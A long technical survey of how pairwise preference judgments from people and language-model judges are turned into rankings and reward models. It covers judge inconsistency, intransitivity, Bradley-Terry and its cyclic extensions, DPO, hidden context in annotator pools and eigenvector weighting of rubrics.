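Feng and colleagues tested people and language models with Sage, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. The judge compares each of the 15 pairs of answers to a question twice, once in each order, which gives 30 verdicts. Feng and colleagues report the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places, and the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all 30 to fit a ranking with ties.

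| Judge | Order changes, easy | Order changes, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 20 graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The students judged a sample of 50 questions, and their results look about as inconsistent as those of a middling model. The results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students to stop anyone from remembering an earlier answer. The human figures therefore include disagreement between people, while each model's figures measure only inconsistency within that model. The human figures are good evidence that pooled human labels are inconsistent, but they don't show that individual students contradicted themselves this often.

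The last two columns also make the problem look more circular than it is. Whenever a pair's two verdicts conflict, at least one has to change, even if there are no cycles. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, conflicts in 25% of the 15 pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. Such conflicts account for about nine tenths or more of the changes for all 13 models on that set, and about three quarters for the students.

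### Cycles or indecision?

Brocai and Becker (2026) separate strict cycles from violations of transitivity that involve ties in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Six small language models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, as in *TrustJudge*. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every model on both sets, but between 4% and 29% of triads had two tied pairs and one pair with a winner.

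Those violations can occur even when each item has a single score. Say X, Y and Z have scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and a judge can only tell items apart when their scores differ by more than 1. The judge will call X and Y equal and Y and Z equal, but prefer X to Z. The ties aren't transitive, but the scores and the threshold fully explain the judgments. No set of scores can explain a strict cycle in this way.

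The models' inconsistencies fit this account. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after a swap for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that close pairs also matter less for the overall ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing one label changes the log-likelihood by the size of the score difference, so mistakes about distant pairs distort the ranking most. Across the 12 combinations of model and data set, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the resulting ranking matched human ratings. The rate of intransitivity correlated at −0.61, which was not statistically significant.

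This is a convincing warning against choosing a judge by its total number of violations. It is weaker evidence that intransitivity is harmless, because −0.61 is a fairly strong correlation in the expected direction and 12 points are too few to rule out a relationship. The absence of cycles also depends partly on how the researchers scored the verdicts. Under that scoring, a judge that always chose the first answer would tie every pair and look perfectly transitive. In the triage study, which showed each pair in one random order, the same bias would produce wins and losses, some of which would form cycles.

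Close pairs matter more when all the candidates are good. A developer choosing the best of several answers from one model faces something like Sage's hard set, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs. Picking one at random does little harm if the answers are equally good, but if they differ in ways the judge weighs inconsistently, the choice depends on the order in which the judge received them.

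### Modelling the cycle instead of averaging it out

Okahara and colleagues extend Bradley-Terry so that it can represent cycles. Without extra information about the items, their model is

log-odds of i beating j = s(i) − s(j) + c(i,j),

where c is the curl part. For the pure cycle of X, Y and Z, the scores can be zero and c can supply the 80% win rates.

The scores and the curl part together give the model one free parameter per pair, so without further restrictions it could fit every observed share exactly, including the noise. The researchers therefore use a horseshoe prior, which pulls the curl coefficients strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data clearly support them. One shrinkage parameter applies to all the coefficients, and each coefficient also has its own. With few labels the model behaves much like Bradley-Terry, and it moves further from Bradley-Terry as evidence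 of cycles accumulates.

The amount of shrinkage can affect the ranking as well as the cycles. For the four responses, if we ignore the prior on the scores, shrinking the curl to zero gives the Bradley-Terry scores, which rank B first. With no shrinkage, the model fits the observed log-odds exactly and its scores match HodgeRank's, which rank A first.

The researchers simulated ten items with 20 comparisons per pair and strong cycles. The 95% intervals from a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry contained a pair's true log-odds only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the model with curl. For the part of the log-odds due to scores, the figures were 92% and 95%. Ignoring the cycles therefore harmed predictions for individual pairs far more than it harmed the scores. The researchers simulated the data from their own family of models, which favours their method.

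Their main real example is a record of 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937. Here the model also includes terms for sex and for whether two birds were mates. Males usually beat females, with an estimated advantage of 1.77 on the log-odds scale, but between mates the female had a slight advantage. The curl part made up 43% of the squared log-odds, and the terms for sex and mating explained about a third of that part. Some of the rest may reflect changes over time, because the model combines all the months and the original observer reported that females tended to dominate their mates during the breeding season.

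Every sample from the fitted model violated weak stochastic transitivity, so no ranking could agree with all the pairwise preferences. The researchers offer two alternatives. A blockwise ranking puts one group above another only if every member of the first credibly beats every member of the second, and leaves the order within each group open. A dominance graph has an arrow for every credible win, including wins that form cycles. In both cases, the user chooses what share of the claims may be wrong on average.

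With a limit of 0.1%, all ten canaries fell into a single block. The dominance graph was more informative because it showed individual cycles, such as one in which a female dominated her mate, her mate dominated another male, and that male dominated her. For nine guanacos with only 503 recorded interactions, the model gave a 63% probability that weak transitivity held. It placed the only adult male last with good support, but the finer distinctions among the females depended on the prior.

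Grouping into blocks can be cautious, as the four responses show. If we consider each pair separately and treat all win probabilities as equally likely before seeing the data, C's 12–8 record against D gives an 81% probability that C is really preferred. Requiring 80% gives two blocks, with A, B and C above D. Requiring 90% puts all four in one block, although Bradley-Terry places D clearly last by combining evidence across pairs. The full model also combines evidence through its scores, so it would be less cautious than this pair-by-pair calculation.

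The model is practical only for small sets of items with many comparisons. With 1,000 items, the curl part has almost 500,000 dimensions, and each round of the fitting algorithm must factorise a matrix with that many rows and columns. The data cannot determine the curl of a pair with no labels, so the estimate comes from the prior and any information about the items.

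## How are preference labels turned into a reward model?

A reward model is a function, r(x,y), that scores any response y to any prompt x. The methods described so far produce a table of scores for only the items that someone compared, which is not enough for training a language model because the model keeps writing new responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model based on Bradley-Terry as the canonical one.

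Christiano and colleagues used this approach in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), with video clips instead of text. People watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or said they could not compare them. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers left out pairs that people could not compare. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT (2022) with showing how much the approach could do for language models. In the standard form of the approach, developers fine-tune a language model on good example responses, train a reward model on preference labels, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model earn higher rewards.

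### What one label changes

To collect a label, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, and an annotator marks the better one. The reward network often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. Write r⁺ for the network's score for the winner and r⁻ for its score for the loser. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of the observed label is

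p = 1 / (1 + exp(r⁻ − r⁺)),

and the loss is −log p, averaged over all labels. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood, as before, except that the scores now come from the network's weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is

−(1 − p) [∇r⁺ − ∇r⁻].

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The size of the step depends on 1 − p, the probability the network gave to the wrong result. The same factor appears in the Elo update.

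Suppose a toy reward model uses two features of a response, the number of correct facts and the length in hundreds of words, with weights of 0.1 and 0.6. The winner has one correct fact and 100 words, so it scores 0.7. The loser has no correct facts and 200 words, so it scores 1.2. The label then has a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises the weight on facts by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 to 0.41 and lowers the weight on length by the same amount to 0.29. The winner still scores 0.70, but the loser drops to 0.58, and the label's probability rises to 0.53.

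The label changes scores for every prompt, whereas in a table it would have changed only the scores of those two responses. Before the step, the model gave 100 words with no correct facts a score of 0.6 and a very short answer with one correct fact a score of 0.1. Afterwards the short answer scores higher, by 0.41 to 0.29, although nobody compared the two. Real reward models use thousands of learned features that don't have such clear names, but information spreads between prompts in the same way. Mistakes spread too, so if the winners in the data merely happen to be longer, the model may learn to give longer responses higher scores everywhere.

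### From rewards to a language model

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability before this stage. The developer maximises the average over the model's own responses of

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

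The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The best possible model under this objective has

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

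where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose the model started out equally likely to write A, B, C or D, and the rewards are their Bradley-Terry scores. If β is 1, the trained model writes B 38% of the time, A 34%, C 20% and D 8%, which are the Bradley-Terry worths. If β is 0.1, it writes B 75% of the time, A 25% and the others almost never. So a preference for B over A that the labels barely support becomes a threefold difference in how often the model writes each one.

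Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies Z(x) and the terms Z(x) divides by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. The constants that preference labels cannot determine therefore do not matter for this objective.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula to avoid training a separate reward network. Solving it for the reward gives

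r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) would be expensive to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. Writing h(y) for β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the loss for one label becomes

−log [1 / (1 + exp(h(y⁻) − h(y⁺)))],

where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with h as the score. The developer minimises it by adjusting the language model directly, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable relative to the starting model. As before, labels that the model currently gets wrong count for more. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

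With β at 0.1, a model that has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's predicts the label with a probability of only 53%. To reach 75%, the ratio between the two probabilities must grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Small changes to the probability of each word or part of a word are enough to produce this growth, because the probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of them.

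In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement-learning method, and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, but it learns from a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones. Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that methods like this need data covering every response a model might become likely to produce, whereas reinforcement learning needs to cover only those the best model would produce. They use this result to explain findings that reinforcement learning does better when the preference data lack diversity.

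Direct preference optimization changes how developers use the labels, but it still assumes that one score per response explains them. Any problem this assumption causes therefore affects both direct preference optimization and reward modeling.

### Why not use an eigenvector or HodgeRank?

With one label per pair, every result is unanimous, so the odds and log-odds that these methods use are infinite. Smoothing doesn't help much, because adding half a win to each side gives every labelled pair the same log-odds margin of 1.10, so every winner scores 0.55 and every loser −0.55. The comparison graph is also disconnected, and none of these methods can score a new response.

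A table of scores has no entry for a new response, whether the scores come from Bradley-Terry or another ranking method. Sun and colleagues compare the problem to predicting how a new sports team will do before it has played. Analysts use features such as the team's players or funding, and in 1973 Springall extended Bradley-Terry by making each score a weighted sum of features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network recovers the true reward differences with enough labels, assuming that Bradley-Terry holds, the true reward varies smoothly with the features, and the compared responses don't differ too much in reward.

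HodgeRank's squared error can be used with a network too. One variant of direct preference optimization, Identity Preference Optimization, replaces the logarithmic loss with

[h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − 1]²,

as Raheja and Pochhi describe. This fits score differences to a margin of 1 for every label. If the scores could take any values, the result would be the same as HodgeRank with differences in shares as margins, because the wins and losses for each pair average out to that difference. The aim was to stop overfitting to unanimous labels. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with one label always falls if the score difference grows, whereas the squared loss is lowest at a difference of exactly 1.

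Eigenvector methods are harder to adapt because an eigenvector depends on the whole matrix of comparisons and doesn't split into separate losses for individual labels. Networks are usually trained on small batches of labels, so a loss that is a sum over labels has a considerable practical advantage.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the loss finds when Bradley-Terry is wrong. Let q be the true probability that one response beats another, and p the probability under the reward model. The KL divergence between the two is

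q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. They prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of this divergence over all pairs, where each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. Training therefore looks for the closest Bradley-Terry model, and "closest" depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

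This choice can decide the ranking. In the earlier cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.8. The scores were equal because all three pairs appeared equally often. If X and Y appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for X, 0 for Z and −0.57 for Y. The model then gives X a 64% chance of beating Z, although the true figure is 20%. If Y and Z appeared together most often instead, Y would come first. The judges are the same in every case, and more labels in the same proportions would not change the result.

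Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with two sets of simulated preferences. One set followed a Bradley-Terry model. The other did not, but its closest Bradley-Terry fit was that same model. As the number of labels increased from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed Bradley-Terry, but was still 6.6 points for the other.

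They also give a condition under which Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution and the loser from another, independently. Write a(y) for the chance of drawing y as a winner and b(y) for the chance of drawing it as a loser. The odds of y beating z are then

a(y) b(z) / [a(z) b(y)],

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a(y)/b(y) as the worth of y. Developers can meet the condition by having a strong model write the winners and a weak one write the losers. But the reward then measures how much more likely a response is to come from the strong model, which might depend on its style as much as its quality. The condition is likely to fail if someone creates each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

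These failures are hard to see in ordinary preference data because separate pairs form no loops in which labels could be inconsistent. They appear only in predictions for new pairs, where they look like any other error.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in their score difference is smaller than the true difference, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. They bound the share of pairs in the right order from below, for any positive k, by

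P(margin is at least k) − D × C / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and C falls as labels accumulate and rises with the flexibility of the network. The remaining quantity, λ, measures connectivity. It is close to zero if two candidate reward functions could nearly agree on all the compared pairs and still disagree about the responses used for testing.

For a table of scores, λ is equivalent to an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian that is zero when the comparison graph is disconnected. For a weighted sum of features, a graph of separate pairs may be enough if the labelled pairs differ in enough ways. In the toy model, suppose every winner has one more correct fact than the loser and 100 fewer words. Adding the same number to both weights then leaves every prediction unchanged, so λ is zero. No number of such labels can determine whether a longer answer with more facts is better than a shorter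 one with fewer.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on four public datasets. They trained one reward model on 10,000 labels from each dataset, using a weighted sum of features from a language model. They then tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a broad set of comparisons that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
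|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

They conclude that connectivity helps explain why SHP did better than the first two datasets despite smaller margins. This is plausible, since those two concentrate on safety, but four datasets are too few to confirm it. PKU-SafeRLHF has much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. Their simulations give clearer support, since accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. However, high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and increasing it did not help when the margins were too small.

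### Pooling people who want different things

Preference datasets often combine labels from people with different aims. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, scores that can take any value, and a penalty on large scores. It extends the result that Bradley-Terry ranks items by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

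One example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the minority who need the grant.

A version with three responses shows how the Borda count works. P gives essay tips, Q adds a short note about grants, and R discusses only grants. Suppose 60% of users prefer P to Q and Q to R, and the other 40% prefer Q to R and R to P.

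| Response | Preferred to P | Preferred to Q | Preferred to R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model ranks Q first and gives it a 58% chance of beating P, although only 40% of users prefer Q to P. Without R in the data, P would come first. Whether the chatbot mentions grants therefore depends on whether the data include R, which nobody prefers to Q. Ranking Q first is a reasonable compromise here, but it results from which responses were compared, not from how much the grants matter to anyone.

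The labels don't directly record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels. Bradley-Terry recovers it when each response's hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution, as with ordinary random noise. It fails when a minority cares much more than the majority about one response, as in the grant example.

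They also studied HH-RLHF, in which half the labels favour the more helpful response and half the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 4%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. The model trained only on harmlessness was 50% accurate at judging helpfulness, no better than chance.

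Their remedy is for the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that the labels reflect conflicting aims. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions penalises those that are good by one standard and terrible by another. In the better of two versions, this reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13%. Helpfulness accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels.

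### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs Bradley-Terry. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This choice depends only on the order of the rewards, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works equally well.

One proposal is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, using only that response and not its opponent as input. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates each response's win rate against typical opponents. If opponents are chosen at random, this win rate is the Borda count, so with enough labels the classifier and an unrestricted Bradley-Terry model should rank the responses in the same order. The classifier would overrate responses that faced much weaker opponents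 than others did.

The researchers ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, using an existing reward model to simulate the annotators and to judge the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed Bradley-Terry exactly, so when it did worse, the cause must have been the difficulty of training with limited data, not a wrong assumption. The experiments trained only small models on fixed features, so it isn't clear that the classifiers' advantage would carry over to training a whole network.

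The argument from order doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the earlier example with β at 1, raising D's score from −0.98 to −0.05 would still leave it just below C. But the language model would then write D 18% of the time instead of 8%. The sizes of the score differences matter for this objective, and Bradley-Terry at least gives them a definite meaning.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models most when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. An even match gives the most information about a score difference, but a reward model learns feature weights, and larger differences between responses reveal more about those. With a single feature, a comparison is most informative about its weight when the better response wins about 92% of the time. Comparisons across prompts would also connect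 the comparison graphs of different prompts, which are otherwise separate. The simulated annotators in the study could easily label such pairs because they had a score for every response, but people might struggle to say whether a poem is better than a legal summary.

### Where the eigenvector is useful: weighting a rubric

The eigenvector method has been used in rubric-based AI evaluation, where the table of pairwise comparisons is small and complete. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, a language model checks which ones the response meets, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. With equal weights, minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

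Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the analytic hierarchy process to evaluate answers in *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses*. They had language models compare the answers in pairs under ten criteria, then used eigenvectors to turn the comparisons into scores. With GPT-4, this method agreed with the reference rankings better than plain pairwise comparison did on all four datasets, though on one the result was only 65.4% to 65.3%. The models tended to rate the criteria as "almost the same" in importance, so the researchers asked for a ranking of the criteria and derived the weights from that.

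Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, compares a rubric's criteria in pairs. A language model receives the prompt, the whole rubric and two criteria, and decides which criterion matters more or that neither does. It judges each pair in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion's entry against the other in a comparison matrix is a fixed ratio α. Otherwise, the entry is 1. If the matrix's consistency ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, using its earlier answers and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. The principal eigenvector of the final matrix gives the weights.

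In the example about France, a ratio of 3 would give weights of 0.6 to correctness and 0.2 each to the heading and the closing, so the right answer would win by 0.6 to 0.4. A ratio of 2 would produce a tie. In general, one essential criterion outweighs m equally minor ones only if the ratio α is greater than m, so a fixed ratio is a limitation for long rubrics.

The fixed ratio can also make judgments fail the consistency test when they don't contradict each other. If the first of three criteria beats the second, the second beats the third and the first beats the third, all at a ratio of 3, the consistency ratio is about 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, prove that the eigenvector still keeps such criteria in the right order, and choose the threshold separately for each benchmark.

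The method was tested on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. MAPLE combines comparisons of criteria with a Bradley-Terry model. The last two columns show two variants of the new method, one that compares all pairs of criteria in a single query and one that omits the consistency check and revision.

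| Benchmark | Equal weights | MAPLE | New method | Single query | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 74.5 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

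The new method beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and the best of seven other weighting methods on each benchmark by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Asking about one pair at a time usually helped more than the revision did. The results were similar when other language models acted as verifiers and as judges of importance, except for one small loss in ResearchQA. The researchers chose α for each benchmark, but any tested value of 2 or more beat the strongest alternative on average over four benchmarks, so tuning doesn't explain the whole advantage. The method requires a lot of input, between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt with GPT-4.1.

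None of this shows that the eigenvector is responsible. MAPLE also differs in using several language models and no consistency check, and the researchers did not try the geometric mean or Bradley-Terry on the same comparisons. With a fixed ratio, a criterion's row geometric mean depends only on its wins minus its losses, so it would rank the criteria in the same order as Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half a win. The eigenvector could give a different order only if the comparisons contradicted one another. However, plain Bradley-Terry would give an infinite score to a criterion that beat all the others, and a rubric with one essential requirement often has such a criterion. This is a good reason to use either the eigenvector or the geometric mean here, but not to prefer one to the other.

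He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, come closer to a direct test by comparing eigenvector weights with geometric means of judgments given as ranges instead of single values. The second method does as well or better. They credit the ranges, but the change from eigenvector to geometric mean could also have contributed. Structured evaluation helped weaker judges most. On JudgeBench, using a ten-point scale, it raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT model they tried from 70% with direct scoring to 75%, but direct scoring was best for the strongest judge, at 87%.

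Yang and colleagues also used rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so they did not need a reward model trained on preference labels. They trained three small language models and measured how often each model's responses beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length.

| Language model | Before training | Equal weights | Best other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
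| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

The new method came first in 14 of 15 comparisons across all the benchmarks and models. But GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the final responses, so some of the gain over equal weights may come from training the models to produce responses that GPT-4.1 scores highly.

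## Can a reward model represent circular preferences?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt one score, so its scores can't match the majority preference on every pair if those preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, matching scores exist whenever there is no such cycle. Matching a majority only requires giving the preferred response a higher score, by any amount, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula for the win probability doesn't help.

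They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, at least three labelers each rank all the responses, and every ranking is equally likely. With three labelers and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, whose orders are independent, so the chance that none of those groups forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%.

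Equally likely rankings are unrealistic, so a second theorem uses Luce's choice rule. Each labeler picks a top response with probability proportional to its worth, then repeats this with the remaining responses. The worths must stay between two fixed positive bounds however many responses there are, which ensures that many responses are close in quality.

Under that rule, however, labelers' pairwise preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from the votes of a fixed panel, and they would disappear as the panel grew, for a given set of responses with unequal worths. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect scores to match every majority in a small panel, but it is not evidence that people's underlying preferences are circular.

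### A vector for each response

Some cycles do survive more labels, as in Condorcet's paradox, and representing them takes more than one number per response. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a vector. In two dimensions, with coordinates x and y, the model is

log-odds of i beating j = x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j).

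This product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping i and j changes only its sign. It equals the length of i's vector times the length of j's vector times the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i to j. So i beats j if j lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from i, and three vectors spread around a circle can each beat the next.

For example, suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 0.8. The log-odds are then 1.39 for every pair, and these coordinates reproduce them:

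| Item | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.265 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.633 | 1.096 |
| Paper | −0.633 | −1.096 |

For rock against scissors, the product is 1.265 × 1.096 − 0 × (−0.633) = 1.39. The other two pairs give the same result because the items in each pair are also a third of a turn apart.

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response has y = 1, so the log-odds are x(i) − x(j) and x is the score. All the vectors then lie on the same side of the origin, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

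With more dimensions, the model adds up one such product for each pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with enough dimensions can reproduce any table of log-odds, including its noise. Fitting the log-odds of A, B, C and D exactly requires four dimensions. The best two-dimensional fit accounts for 89% of their squared size, compared with 72% for HodgeRank's scores, but it has five free parameters instead of three.

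A neural network computes the vectors from the prompt and the response, so comparing K responses takes K runs of the network. Earlier models that could represent cycles took two responses as input, so they needed on the order of K² runs, and their results depended on which response came first.

To test the model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In one, they ranked some pairs by honesty, others by truthfulness and the rest by helpfulness, so that the preferences formed cycles. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 67%. The test confirms that the network can learn cycles, but the researchers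 created these cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair.

### Adding a score back

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes, adds a Bradley-Terry score r to the product of vectors:

log-odds of i beating j = r(i) − r(j) + (skew-symmetric product of v(i) and v(j)).

The hybrid model's split into a score and a remainder parallels HodgeRank's split into a gradient part and a curl part. In the theory behind the model, a response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, like HodgeRank's row average, and the remainder averages zero for every response. There is no harmonic part because the model assigns log-odds to every pair.

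The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and training does not enforce this. In one trained model, the unit-length vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may therefore carry some ranking information. Subtracting the average vector from each response's vector after training could repair the split. The original product then separates into a purely cyclic product and a difference between two numbers, which belongs in the score.

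The researchers argue for a separate score using the example of an item that beats every member of a cycle, such as rock, paper and scissors. The General Preference Model cannot represent such an item in two dimensions, because rock, paper and scissors surround the origin and so can never all lie within half a turn counterclockwise of a fourth item. It can in four dimensions, by putting the cycle in one plane and the fourth item's advantage in the other.

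They also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented alongside a dominant item, one that beats every member of the cycle. Their proof places the cycle's items on the same circle in every plane and shows that no item can beat them all. This rules out only that arrangement, because placing the items on a single larger circle in one plane gives the same log-odds and leaves the other planes free for a dominant item.

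A better example has five items, each of which beats two others and loses to two by equal margins. Fitting those margins exactly takes at least four dimensions, and with only four, the five vectors must add up to zero. Any new item's log-odds against the five then also add up to zero, so it cannot beat them all. An exact fit in four dimensions therefore has this limitation, but two more dimensions would remove it. The hybrid model is a General Preference Model with two extra coordinates, the score and a constant.

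### How much of the gain comes from cycles?

The researchers first tested the models on artificial sets of four responses, three in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid models learned to recognise the best response faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

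They then trained all the models on about 80,000 ordinary preference labels and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the correct response out of four. The table shows average accuracy over six categories. "2 + 1" means a two-dimensional vector plus a score.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
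| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 + 1 | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 + 1 | 57.12% | 70.67% |

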